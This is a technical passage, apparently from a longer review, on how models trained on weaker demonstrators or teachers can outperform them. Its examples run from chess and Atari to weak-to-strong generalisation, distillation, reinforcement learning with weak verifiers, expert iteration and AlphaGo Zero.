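To test this, Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games, one character at a time. The training text included the moves and the results, but no board, rules or player ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

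At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not pass its ceiling at any temperature.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the model with the weakest teachers, Stockfish estimated the model's average chance of winning at 37.8% if it sampled its next move at a temperature of 1, and at about 40% if it sampled at 0.001. The lower temperature also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 23% to 30%. In some positions, it added more than five percentage points to the model's chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different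 ways, so the vote removes the blunders.

The paper attributes the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may be something like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 players is not just a matter of random mistakes. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games, players' choices varied less as the rating ceiling rose, as the paper had predicted. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from only three groups of players and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. All three models were also the same size, so the 1500 model may have failed because a network of this size, playing without a board, cannot get much beyond 1500.

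Even so, the chess result is the clearest example of transcendence, because the limit of the demonstrators' ability is known. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. That experiment compared the same models at different temperatures, so it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people whose writing they learned from.

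### Voting on whole answers

A chess move is only a few characters long, but a long written answer has many tokens. The temperature applies to each token separately, and choosing the most probable token each time may not produce the most probable answer. Suppose that one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, while another leads to three different answers with a probability of 20% each. A student at a very low temperature chooses the second word, because its total is 60%, and ends up with a 20% answer, whereas a vote on whole answers would have chosen the 40% one.

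Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use an example like this to argue that ordinary low-temperature sampling wastes some of a model's ability. Their alternative favours answers that are probable as a whole. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, and rewrites from there. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the more probable one, and repeats this as the answer grows. With no verifier or further training, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered.

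Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computation, such methods mostly search for answers that are probable under the model rather than sample from the intended distribution. A simpler search, which repeatedly discards the least probable unfinished answers and duplicates the rest, reproduced most of the gains from one of these methods. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the intended distribution closely, the models beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only if they already suited the task reasonably well. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses the same issue in terms of whether right answers are more probable under the model than wrong ones. This is close to the condition for the vote, since favouring probable answers helps only if those answers are right.

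### People who know different things

When demonstrators mostly answer the questions they are good at, a copy can gain from their different skills even without a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *skill selection*, where the copy follows whoever knows the subject. The paper also studies *skill denoising*, which removes scattered errors, and *skill generalisation*, which combines knowledge that no single demonstrator has.

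For skill selection with two demonstrators, they derived a condition that must hold if the copy is to beat both. Let $r_A(s)$ be A's expected score on question $s$, and let $g(A \mid s)$ be the chance that a recorded answer to that question came from A. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_A(s) - r_B(s))\,(g(A \mid s) - g(B \mid s))\big] > 0$$

Roughly, each demonstrator must tend to answer the questions on which they are better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the running example, it holds when A supplies 80% of the answers to both types of question, but the resulting copy scores below A. Replacing one of A's answers with one of B's loses 60 percentage points on the first type and gains 30 on the second, so the copy beats A only if B's share of the answers is more than twice as large on the second type as on the first. If B supplies 20% of the answers to the first type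 and 60% to the second, the copy beats A with a score of 63%.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three cases on facts about fictional people and places, which could not have been in the language models' existing training data. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, then trained a model on paragraphs attributed to those experts.

In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts. GPT-2, a small language model, learned from all of them and answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it chose its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. Choosing the most probable answer works like a vote among the experts, and the vote was usually right even though four out of five of their beliefs were false, because the false beliefs were scattered at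 random over many alternatives.

For skill selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert knowledge of areas covering 1% or 10% of the facts. They also varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. In the loosest setting, experts wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up in areas where they knew nothing. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more closely to their subjects.

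Skill generalisation was much harder. One expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, but neither could say where the film's director was born. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, learned the separate facts almost perfectly. It also trained on 80,000 combined questions that a single expert could answer. It correctly answered 34% of the combinations that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for guessing from which names and relations tend to occur together. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in different ways raised the model's score to 37%. When it could write down the intermediate step, such as the director's name, before answering, it scored over 60%. As Abreu and colleagues point out, writing the step down turns the problem back into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half.

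Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes between beating the best person on average over all questions and beating the best person on each question. Removing noise and following specialists easily achieve the first but cannot achieve the second, because the model only repeats what someone knew about each question. The model's answer to the film question meets the second standard, because no expert in the experiment could have answered it except by luck. However, any of the experts could have answered it if told the missing fact, and the model combined their knowledge by a method they already used. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

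### Predicting people and being one

The arguments so far concern what a student can recover from the demonstrators' answers. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the training task itself can require more ability than the people who wrote the text had.

His simplest example is a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the text from left to right gets the product first and has to find the factors, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist can write up a result in minutes once the experiment is over, but predicting the result in advance may be impossible for anyone. People also spend hours or days polishing a text that the model must predict one token at a time, with limited computation for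 each.

Yudkowsky also applied this to mistakes. An actress who knows someone well enough can predict their errors and reproduce them on stage, but that doesn't make her equally prone to them. He concluded that predicting human text is harder than being a human.

Several commenters accepted his view that such training has no natural limit at human ability but disputed this last step. One pointed out that being a human is open-ended too, since more intelligent people do better at it. Another objection was that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss that a real model will reach. A model can predict most text well without learning to factor large numbers, and Yudkowsky himself said that GPT models would not manage it. Improvements beyond human ability would still lower the loss, but that does not show that training will produce them.

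The recorded answers in the list of primes are correct, so a perfect predictor would give the correct factors when it writes, and would outperform any person who had only the product to work from. This is compatible with Proposition 1, because whoever wrote the list knew the factors before writing the product, so the recorded behaviour is already perfect. Any text can teach a model this way if it reports something its author learned by measuring, experimenting or looking it up.

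However, a model that evaluates chess positions better can also imitate mistakes more accurately. If it can predict when a weak player will lose their queen, and it samples at a temperature of 1, it will lose the queen as often as the player would.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests that this gap between understanding and behaviour is real. Karvonen trained a model to predict the next character in records of real games and found that its activations represented the board and an estimate of the players' skill. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times, so the model could play better than it did by default. However, the experiment compared the model with its own ordinary play, which doesn't show whether it could beat the best players in its training data.

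Whether a model beats its demonstrators might also depend on how the prompt is worded. Cunningham imagines a model that has found a regularity in old astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer would, since that is how such questions are usually answered. If the prompt is instead the beginning of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should use the regularity and give a better answer. Cunningham says he knows of no clear example of a language model beating people this way.

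### Learning from ranked failures

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Cunningham therefore counts learning from their judgements as another way to outperform them, and cites a text-summarising system trained this way. Other people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he notes that the human writers may have been aiming at something different.

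Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, applied a similar idea to demonstrations that were all poor. Their method, T-REX, needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It first trains a network $\hat{r}$ to give each situation a score, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If demonstration $d_j$ ranks above $d_i$, the loss for that pair is

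$$-\log \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in d_j} \hat{r}(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in d_i} \hat{r}(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in d_j} \hat{r}(s)}$$

For example, if the network's scores total 3 for the better demonstration and 1 for the worse one, the loss is 0.13, and reversing the totals raises it to 2.13. In practice, the network is trained on pairs of short clips from the demonstrations, so a few recordings provide thousands of training pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy with the network's scores as the reward.

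Brown and colleagues tried this on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from a reinforcement learning agent at early stages of its training. They hid the on-screen score, so the network had to learn what made some demonstrations better than others. The table compares T-REX with a form of behaviour cloning that also had no access to the demonstrator's actions. The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs.

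| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while cloning scored below the average demonstration in all eight. The exception was *Hero*, where T-REX scored nothing, probably because its learned reward was unreliable for play that was better than the demonstrations. The reward was also poor for *Q\*bert*, yet the policy found a repeatable way to score points that none of the demonstrations contained, by luring an enemy off the edge of the playing area. When trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best of them in three out of five games.

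This is a much bigger improvement than the chess models made, but T-REX was given a ranking of the demonstrations, which cloning doesn't use. Reversing the ranking would teach it to prefer bad play. Even an unreliable ranking was useful. When people were paid to compare videos of the games, their judgements agreed with the true scores only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

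In another test, on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by when the learner had produced them. The results were comparable in most cases. Nobody had to judge the demonstrations, but the order was informative only because the learner had been improving by training on the true reward. T-REX also needs an environment to practise in. It supports the view that a student can surpass poor demonstrators, but the student does so by reinforcement learning, using a goal learned from the ranked demonstrations.

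### What the demonstrations must contain

Without a ranking or a reward, a student depends on what its demonstrators got right. A vote among them works only if their errors are independent enough that no wrong answer is more common than the right one. If most people share a misconception, adding demonstrators makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Complementary skills among demonstrators can help a model avoid widely shared misconceptions, because a few specialists can outweigh everyone else in the data if they write most of the text on their subject. Cunningham points out that this can backfire. The people who write most about astrology or conspiracy theories are often the least accurate, so a model that imitates them will answer questions about astrology as an astrologer would.

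Both methods also need some demonstrator to give the right answer at least sometimes. If no player ever makes the best move in a position or in any similar one, lowering the temperature makes that move even less likely. The film questions are a partial exception, since the model gave answers that no expert had given. But it still needed experts who knew each part and examples of how to join the parts.

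## The case that a weaker teacher is enough

A student can also beat its teacher if it knows more from the start. Before anyone trains a language model for a particular task, it goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text. A large model may learn most of what the task requires during pretraining. It would then need a teacher only to show it what the task is, and a teacher that often gives wrong answers might be good enough for that.

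### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the correct answers and treated its score as the ceiling. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

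Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 50% of the gap, while a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60% and recover none of it.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, a result Burns and colleagues call *weak-to-strong generalisation*. The size of the gain depended heavily on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size and almost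 nothing when the supervisor was very small. On *reward modelling*, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

In chess, going up in steps helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one. The same procedure helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

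### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

These students were trained to reproduce the labels, so it is odd that they didn't also reproduce the errors. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data the students would have reproduced the errors and recovered none of the gap, as Proposition 1 implies for any exact copy of a single demonstrator. With limited data, the student seems to learn the task more easily than the supervisor's particular mistakes. Larger students reproduced those mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

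The student does eventually learn the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the student's gain is roughly equal to its *misfit*, meaning how far its answers remain from the weak labels after training. The simplest case is geometric. Measure errors by squared distance, and suppose that the functions the student can learn include the truth and form a convex set, so that any blend of two of them is also learnable. Training takes the student to the learnable function closest to the weak labels,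 and a generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem then gives

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This bound assumes that the student can learn the truth. A student that is poor at the task would also fail to fit the labels, but it would not become more accurate.

Burns and colleagues tried to encourage useful disagreement by adding a *confidence loss*. In its simplest form, with $f$ for the student's prediction, $f_w$ for the weak label and $\hat f$ for the student's own prediction rounded to a definite yes or no, the loss is

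$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss with its second argument as the target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the student's own prediction. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the student gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The target becomes 65% "yes", so training no longer pushes the student towards "no". On the language benchmarks, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. It is also risky, because it strengthens the student's confident mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

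Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI repeated the experiment, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which is weak evidence that it helps on a typical dataset, though the original experiments also found little benefit at these sizes. Several other changes, such as training a fresh student on labels that the first student had corrected, did not consistently improve results. EleutherAI tentatively concluded that ordinary training may already extract nearly everything the larger model knows about these tasks.

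*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that students recovered much of the gap when the supervisor was already close to the student's ceiling, but little when the supervisor was far behind. The method would then work worst with very weak supervisors, the case it is meant for. This pattern was less clear on the language benchmarks in the OpenAI experiments, where the largest students could recover much of the gap even with poor supervisors.

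In all these experiments, the extra knowledge most likely came from pretraining. On many language tasks, Burns and colleagues' largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, as they did after fine-tuning on correct answers. The supervisor did not have to teach those models the task, and Burns and colleagues describe its role as drawing out what the student already knows.

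The paper also gives two reasons why its results may be too optimistic. First, the pretraining text came from people, many of whom could do these tasks well, so the student had already learned from demonstrators far better than its supervisor. The text would not contain demonstrations of a future ability that no person has. Second, future models may predict people so well that they learn human mistakes more easily than these students learned the mistakes of small models.

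A small experiment with images tested whether the student needed to have seen demonstrations of the task, as it might have in pretraining text. The student had learned from unlabelled pictures, and its supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student did much better than AlexNet, so it did not need such demonstrations. But it had presumably already learned to tell different kinds of picture apart, so AlexNet only had to supply names for them.

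### Weak teachers during pretraining

If pretraining supplies the missing knowledge, a harder test is whether a weak teacher can help during pretraining itself. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student from scratch on 50 billion tokens of educational web text with each of 24 teachers. The teachers came in four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens.

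The student learned from the real text and the teacher at the same time. With $L_{\text{LM}}$ for the cross-entropy loss on the real next token and $L_{\text{KD}}$ for the forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, the combined loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KD}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary pretraining, and setting it to 1 trains the student only to match the teacher. Lu and Liu tried six values above 0 for each teacher and reported the best one for each measure. Two of their measures use *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The changes in the table are relative to a student trained without a teacher.

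| Teacher | Perplexity on similar text | Perplexity on other kinds of text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30B tokens | 1.2% worse | 0.5% worse | 1.3% better |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens (equal to the student) | 1.0% better | 3.5% better | 1.5% better |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | 3.3% better | 7.6% better | 4.3% better |
| 8B, 30B tokens | 3.2% better | 5.4% better | 4.3% better |
| 8B, 300B tokens | 4.0% better | 7.2% better | 2.8% better |

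The first row has attracted attention because that teacher was smaller than the student and was trained on less text, but the result could easily be noise. The student without a teacher averaged about 40% on the benchmarks, so a relative improvement of 1.3% is only about half a percentage point. A better teacher of the same size, trained on 50 billion tokens, improved the student by only 0.7%. Choosing the best of six settings by the reported score also tends to inflate small gains.

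Other pairings of teacher and student make a better case. A teacher with 3.8 billion parameters improved a student with 8 billion by 4.8% on text unlike the student's training data and by 1.8% on the benchmarks, though the student got slightly worse on text like that data. Both models had trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher equal to the student improved all three measures at every student size that Lu and Liu tried.

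This had a precedent in image recognition. In *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello and colleagues found that students could outperform teachers of the same design. The students probably benefited from the extra information that Hinton and colleagues had found in a teacher's probabilities. Even a mediocre teacher can provide some of that information.

The teacher was never the student's only source of information, though. Burns and colleagues point out that Furlanello's students also had the correct labels, and Lu and Liu's students always had the real text available. The weakest teachers helped most, or did the least damage, when $\alpha$ was 0.2, which leaves four fifths of the weight on the real text. Training on the teacher's probabilities alone was generally worse than mixing. The equal teacher had also read a different sample of the same web collection, so it may have passed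 on something from text the student never saw. These results show that a weak teacher can be a useful addition to good data, but they are little evidence of what it could do without that data.

The table also shows that the strongest teacher was not the best for benchmark accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter teachers, the benefit peaked at 30 billion tokens and was lower after 300 billion, even though the teachers kept improving. Lu and Liu conclude that how well a teacher suits the student matters more than how strong it is.

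### The difference between two weak models

On-policy distillation pulls the student towards its teacher's probabilities, so a weak teacher can pull a better student down. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by using two small models, one better at the task than the other. They take the difference between the two and add it to a frozen copy of the student. If $z$ stands for a model's raw scores for every possible next token, their artificial teacher is

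$$\pi_T = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{better}} - z_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where softmax is the usual function that turns scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the difference counts. The student then learns from this teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation.

Suppose a proof has two possible next steps, and one is right. The worse small model gives the right step a probability of 20%, the better small model gives it 50%, and the student gives it 40%. Going from the worse model to the better one multiplies the odds of the right step by four. With $\alpha = 1$, multiplying the student's odds by the same factor raises its probability from 40% to about 73%. The artificial teacher therefore gives the right step a probability above 50%, which none of the three models does.

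Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of pair on a Qwen3 student with 8 billion parameters. The first was a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The second was the original version of that model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The third was the original version given a correct hint and the same version given a wrong one. The table shows average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

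| Pair of small models | Better model's own score | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| After and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 17.0 | 51.8 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Correct and wrong hint | 14.9 (without a hint) | 17.0 | 18.4 |

The largest gain came from a teacher that was smaller than the student but better at the task. After reinforcement learning, this small model scored almost three times as high as the student. The student then overtook it, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation from the same model left the student at 46.5, just below its teacher. On programming problems, the student improved but did not overtake the small model.

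In that case, the new information came from reinforcement learning, which had used checked answers to train the small model. With the hints, it came from the reference solutions. Comparing two untrained models of different sizes is the purest test, because nobody supplied any answers and both models were worse than the student. The difference between them carries some information about what greater ability looks like, and extending that difference a little further seems to work.

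That gain has another possible explanation. Yu and colleagues mention that Qwen's developers distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from a much larger one. In their experiment, the student ran in a mode that omits the long written reasoning it can also produce. The student may already have been able to score much higher than 17.0, and the contrast may have recovered some of that unused ability. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Yu and colleagues leave open how far weak sources can take a student before the gains stop. They also found that extending the contrast too far, by making $\alpha$ too large, worsens results on most benchmarks.

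Some methods that use weak models still rely on a teacher. *WDL-OPD* (2026) treats a weak checkpoint as a kind of memory and combines its scores with those of a stronger version during training, but both learn from an ordinary frozen teacher.

### A weak teacher with a verifier

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a smaller role. The student learns by reinforcement learning, with a verifier checking its answers, and the weak teacher only affects the size of some training steps.

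At each token, reinforcement learning produces a *gradient* $g$, which is the change to the student's scores that would make rewarded attempts more likely. The teacher has been through reinforcement learning too, and Park and colleagues calculate how that changed its scores at the same point in the text. They keep only the direction of the change, a vector $d$ of length one, and stretch the part of the student's gradient that lies along it:

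$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, $d = (1, 0)$, the stretching factor $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the student's gradient is $(3, 4)$. The new gradient is $(4.5, 4)$. If the verifier pushes the student away from what the teacher learned and the gradient is $(-3, 4)$, the result is $(-4.5, 4)$, so the student moves away from the teacher faster. A zero gradient stays zero, so the teacher can speed up a change that comes from the verifier but can't introduce a new one.

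In one test, an 8-billion-parameter student learned to solve logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model from early in training, solved 29% of the puzzles, while the student reached about 88%. On competition mathematics, the student scored 51.9, averaged over five points during training, compared with 39.4 for reinforcement learning alone and 38.7 for the teacher.

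Park and colleagues also tested Yu's method on two types of puzzle and one set of mathematics problems. Yu's method averaged 49.2, and their own averaged 60.8. Only Park's student received feedback from a verifier, so the scores don't purely compare two ways of using a weak teacher.

The verifier provided most of the information here. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also took the student slightly past the teacher's score in mathematics, but more slowly. The student's gradient aligned less and less with the teacher's direction as training went on, which suggests that the teacher mattered most at the start. The teacher also could not help with a prompt on which all the student's attempts received the same reward, because the method compares attempts with one another. When they all fail, for example, the gradient is zero and cannot be stretched.

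### When weak supervision fails

A verifier may be unreliable or have very few problems to check. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning under these conditions with Qwen and Llama models. They cut the training set to as few as eight problems, put wrong answers in the answer key, or replaced the key with a reward the model computed from its own outputs.

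A small Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining was trained on eight mathematics problems and gained about 30 percentage points on a standard test before its training reward levelled off. Qwen models also kept their gains in mathematics and science when 70% of the answers in the key were wrong, even though each wrong answer was the one the model gave most often. Eight problems can't contain much mathematics, and a mostly wrong key contains even less, so the models must have learned most of it already.

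Llama did much worse. Trained on eight problems, it reached nearly full reward within about 55 steps, compared with about 300 for the mathematical Qwen model, but gained only 11 points on the test. Its performance also suffered when half the answer key was wrong. Qwen had the same trouble with graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data, so the difference was not simply that Qwen was the better family. Without an answer key, rewards based on majority voting helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Rewarding a model for its own certainty eventually made performance collapse in every setting.

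Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, although Rahman and colleagues had expected that the failing models might be producing too little variety. The models differed in how well their reasoning supported their answers. In mathematics, a language model acting as judge found that many of Llama's correct answers did not follow from the steps before them. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Llama had memorised the training problems.

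The study also shows that this kind of training is close to drawing out an ability the model already has. Before training, Rahman and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. The smaller models solved none of the graph problems in 16 attempts, so Rahman and colleagues used only larger models for those.

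To try to repair Llama, they trained the original pretrained version on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. This helped with eight problems and with majority voting, but training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand made the improvement much larger and extended it to the case where 70% of the key was wrong. But the worked solutions came from OpenThoughts, a public collection produced with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, so Llama could learn from weak supervision only after it had copied a stronger teacher.

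## The case that a better teacher can be built from the student

The weak teachers in the last section helped most when the missing knowledge came from somewhere else, such as pretraining or a verifier. The fourth view is that a stronger teacher can be built from the student, because a model usually performs better with help. A Go program plays better if it can look ahead before choosing a move, and a language model solves more problems if it can make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. The model with this help can then teach the same model to work without it.

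### Why a round of training can gain

The trainer gives the current model help, records what it does, trains it to do the same without the help, and repeats the process with the improved model. The help might be a search through possible moves, an answer key, an error message, or several copies of the model working together, as in the iterated amplification proposal.

Proposition 1 allows this. An exact copy still cannot beat its demonstrator, but the demonstrator is now the model with help, which scores higher than the model alone. Let $\pi_k$ be the model after $k$ rounds and $T_k$ the same model with help. The gain from one round is then

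$$R(\pi_{k+1}) - R(\pi_k) = \big[R(T_k) - R(\pi_k)\big] - \big[R(T_k) - R(\pi_{k+1})\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from help, and the second is the loss from copying. If a model solves 40% of problems alone and 60% with help, and the copy solves 55% alone, help adds 20 percentage points and copying loses 5, so the round gains 15. The next round adds help to a model that already solves 55% alone.

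The gains stop when the help adds no more than the copying loses. A model that already produces the answers a search would find gains nothing from searching. Some help can't be copied, because nobody can learn to guess a password by watching someone who knows it. The help also has to be right, because if a verifier accepts wrong answers, every round of training teaches the model to produce more of them.

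### Search as the teacher

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this loop *expert iteration* and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their teacher was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out thousands of imagined games from the current position. It tries moves that have done well so far more often, then plays the move it has explored most.

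They began by training a network to imitate an ordinary search of 10,000 imagined games per move. An earlier group had done something similar for Atari games, using only the move that the search chose, and their network fell well short of the search even with 800,000 examples. Anthony and colleagues used the number of times $n(s,a)$ that the search tried each move $a$, out of a total of $n(s)$:

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

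If the search tries one move 5,200 times and another 4,600 times, the two are probably about equally good. Training only on the chosen move would treat the second as a mistake, while training on the counts gives it a target of 46%. Both kinds of network predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on the counts played better by about 50 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

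After more training on positions from its own games, as in DAgger, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. It played essentially as well as the search without having to simulate 10,000 games to choose a move.

Anthony and colleagues then improved the teacher by using the network to guide its search. They added a bonus to each move in proportion to the network's probability for it, and shrank the bonus as the search gathered evidence about the move. The guided search beat the ordinary one in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but extra computation cannot explain the result, since doubling the number of simulated games in the ordinary search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

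The improved search then trained a better network, which improved the search again. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the searches that had trained earlier networks. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when both used 10,000 imagined games per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Newer versions of MoHex were considerably stronger but unavailable for testing, so Anthony and colleagues did not claim to have the best Hex program.

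### AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for Go, using about 100,000 times as much computation by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. DeepMind (2017) summed up the method by saying that the program "becomes its own teacher".

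For each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 imagined continuations, guided by its network. The network then learned to match the search's move probabilities $\pi_{\text{search}}$ and to predict who would win:

$$L = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, $v$ is the network's prediction of $z$, and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is the behaviour cloning loss with the search as the demonstrator. The program let a new network produce training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network, which protected against learning from a worse teacher.

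After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days, and the table shows its results.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master with search | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan with search | 3,144 |
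| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Even after 40 days, the network scored more than 2,100 points higher with search than without it. The teacher was still far ahead of the student, so the student could still learn from it.

To compare this with copying people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network of the same size. But the self-taught player was much stronger and overtook the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. A network can be better at predicting human moves and worse at playing Go because learning to predict those moves includes learning to predict mistakes. AlphaGo Zero also found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and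 later played previously unknown variations more often.

The KGS games were played by amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how well a network could have done by copying only the best players. AlphaGo Master used the same loop as AlphaGo Zero but started from a network trained on human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the human games may not have been what held it back. But the match does show that the loop can reach this level without human games.

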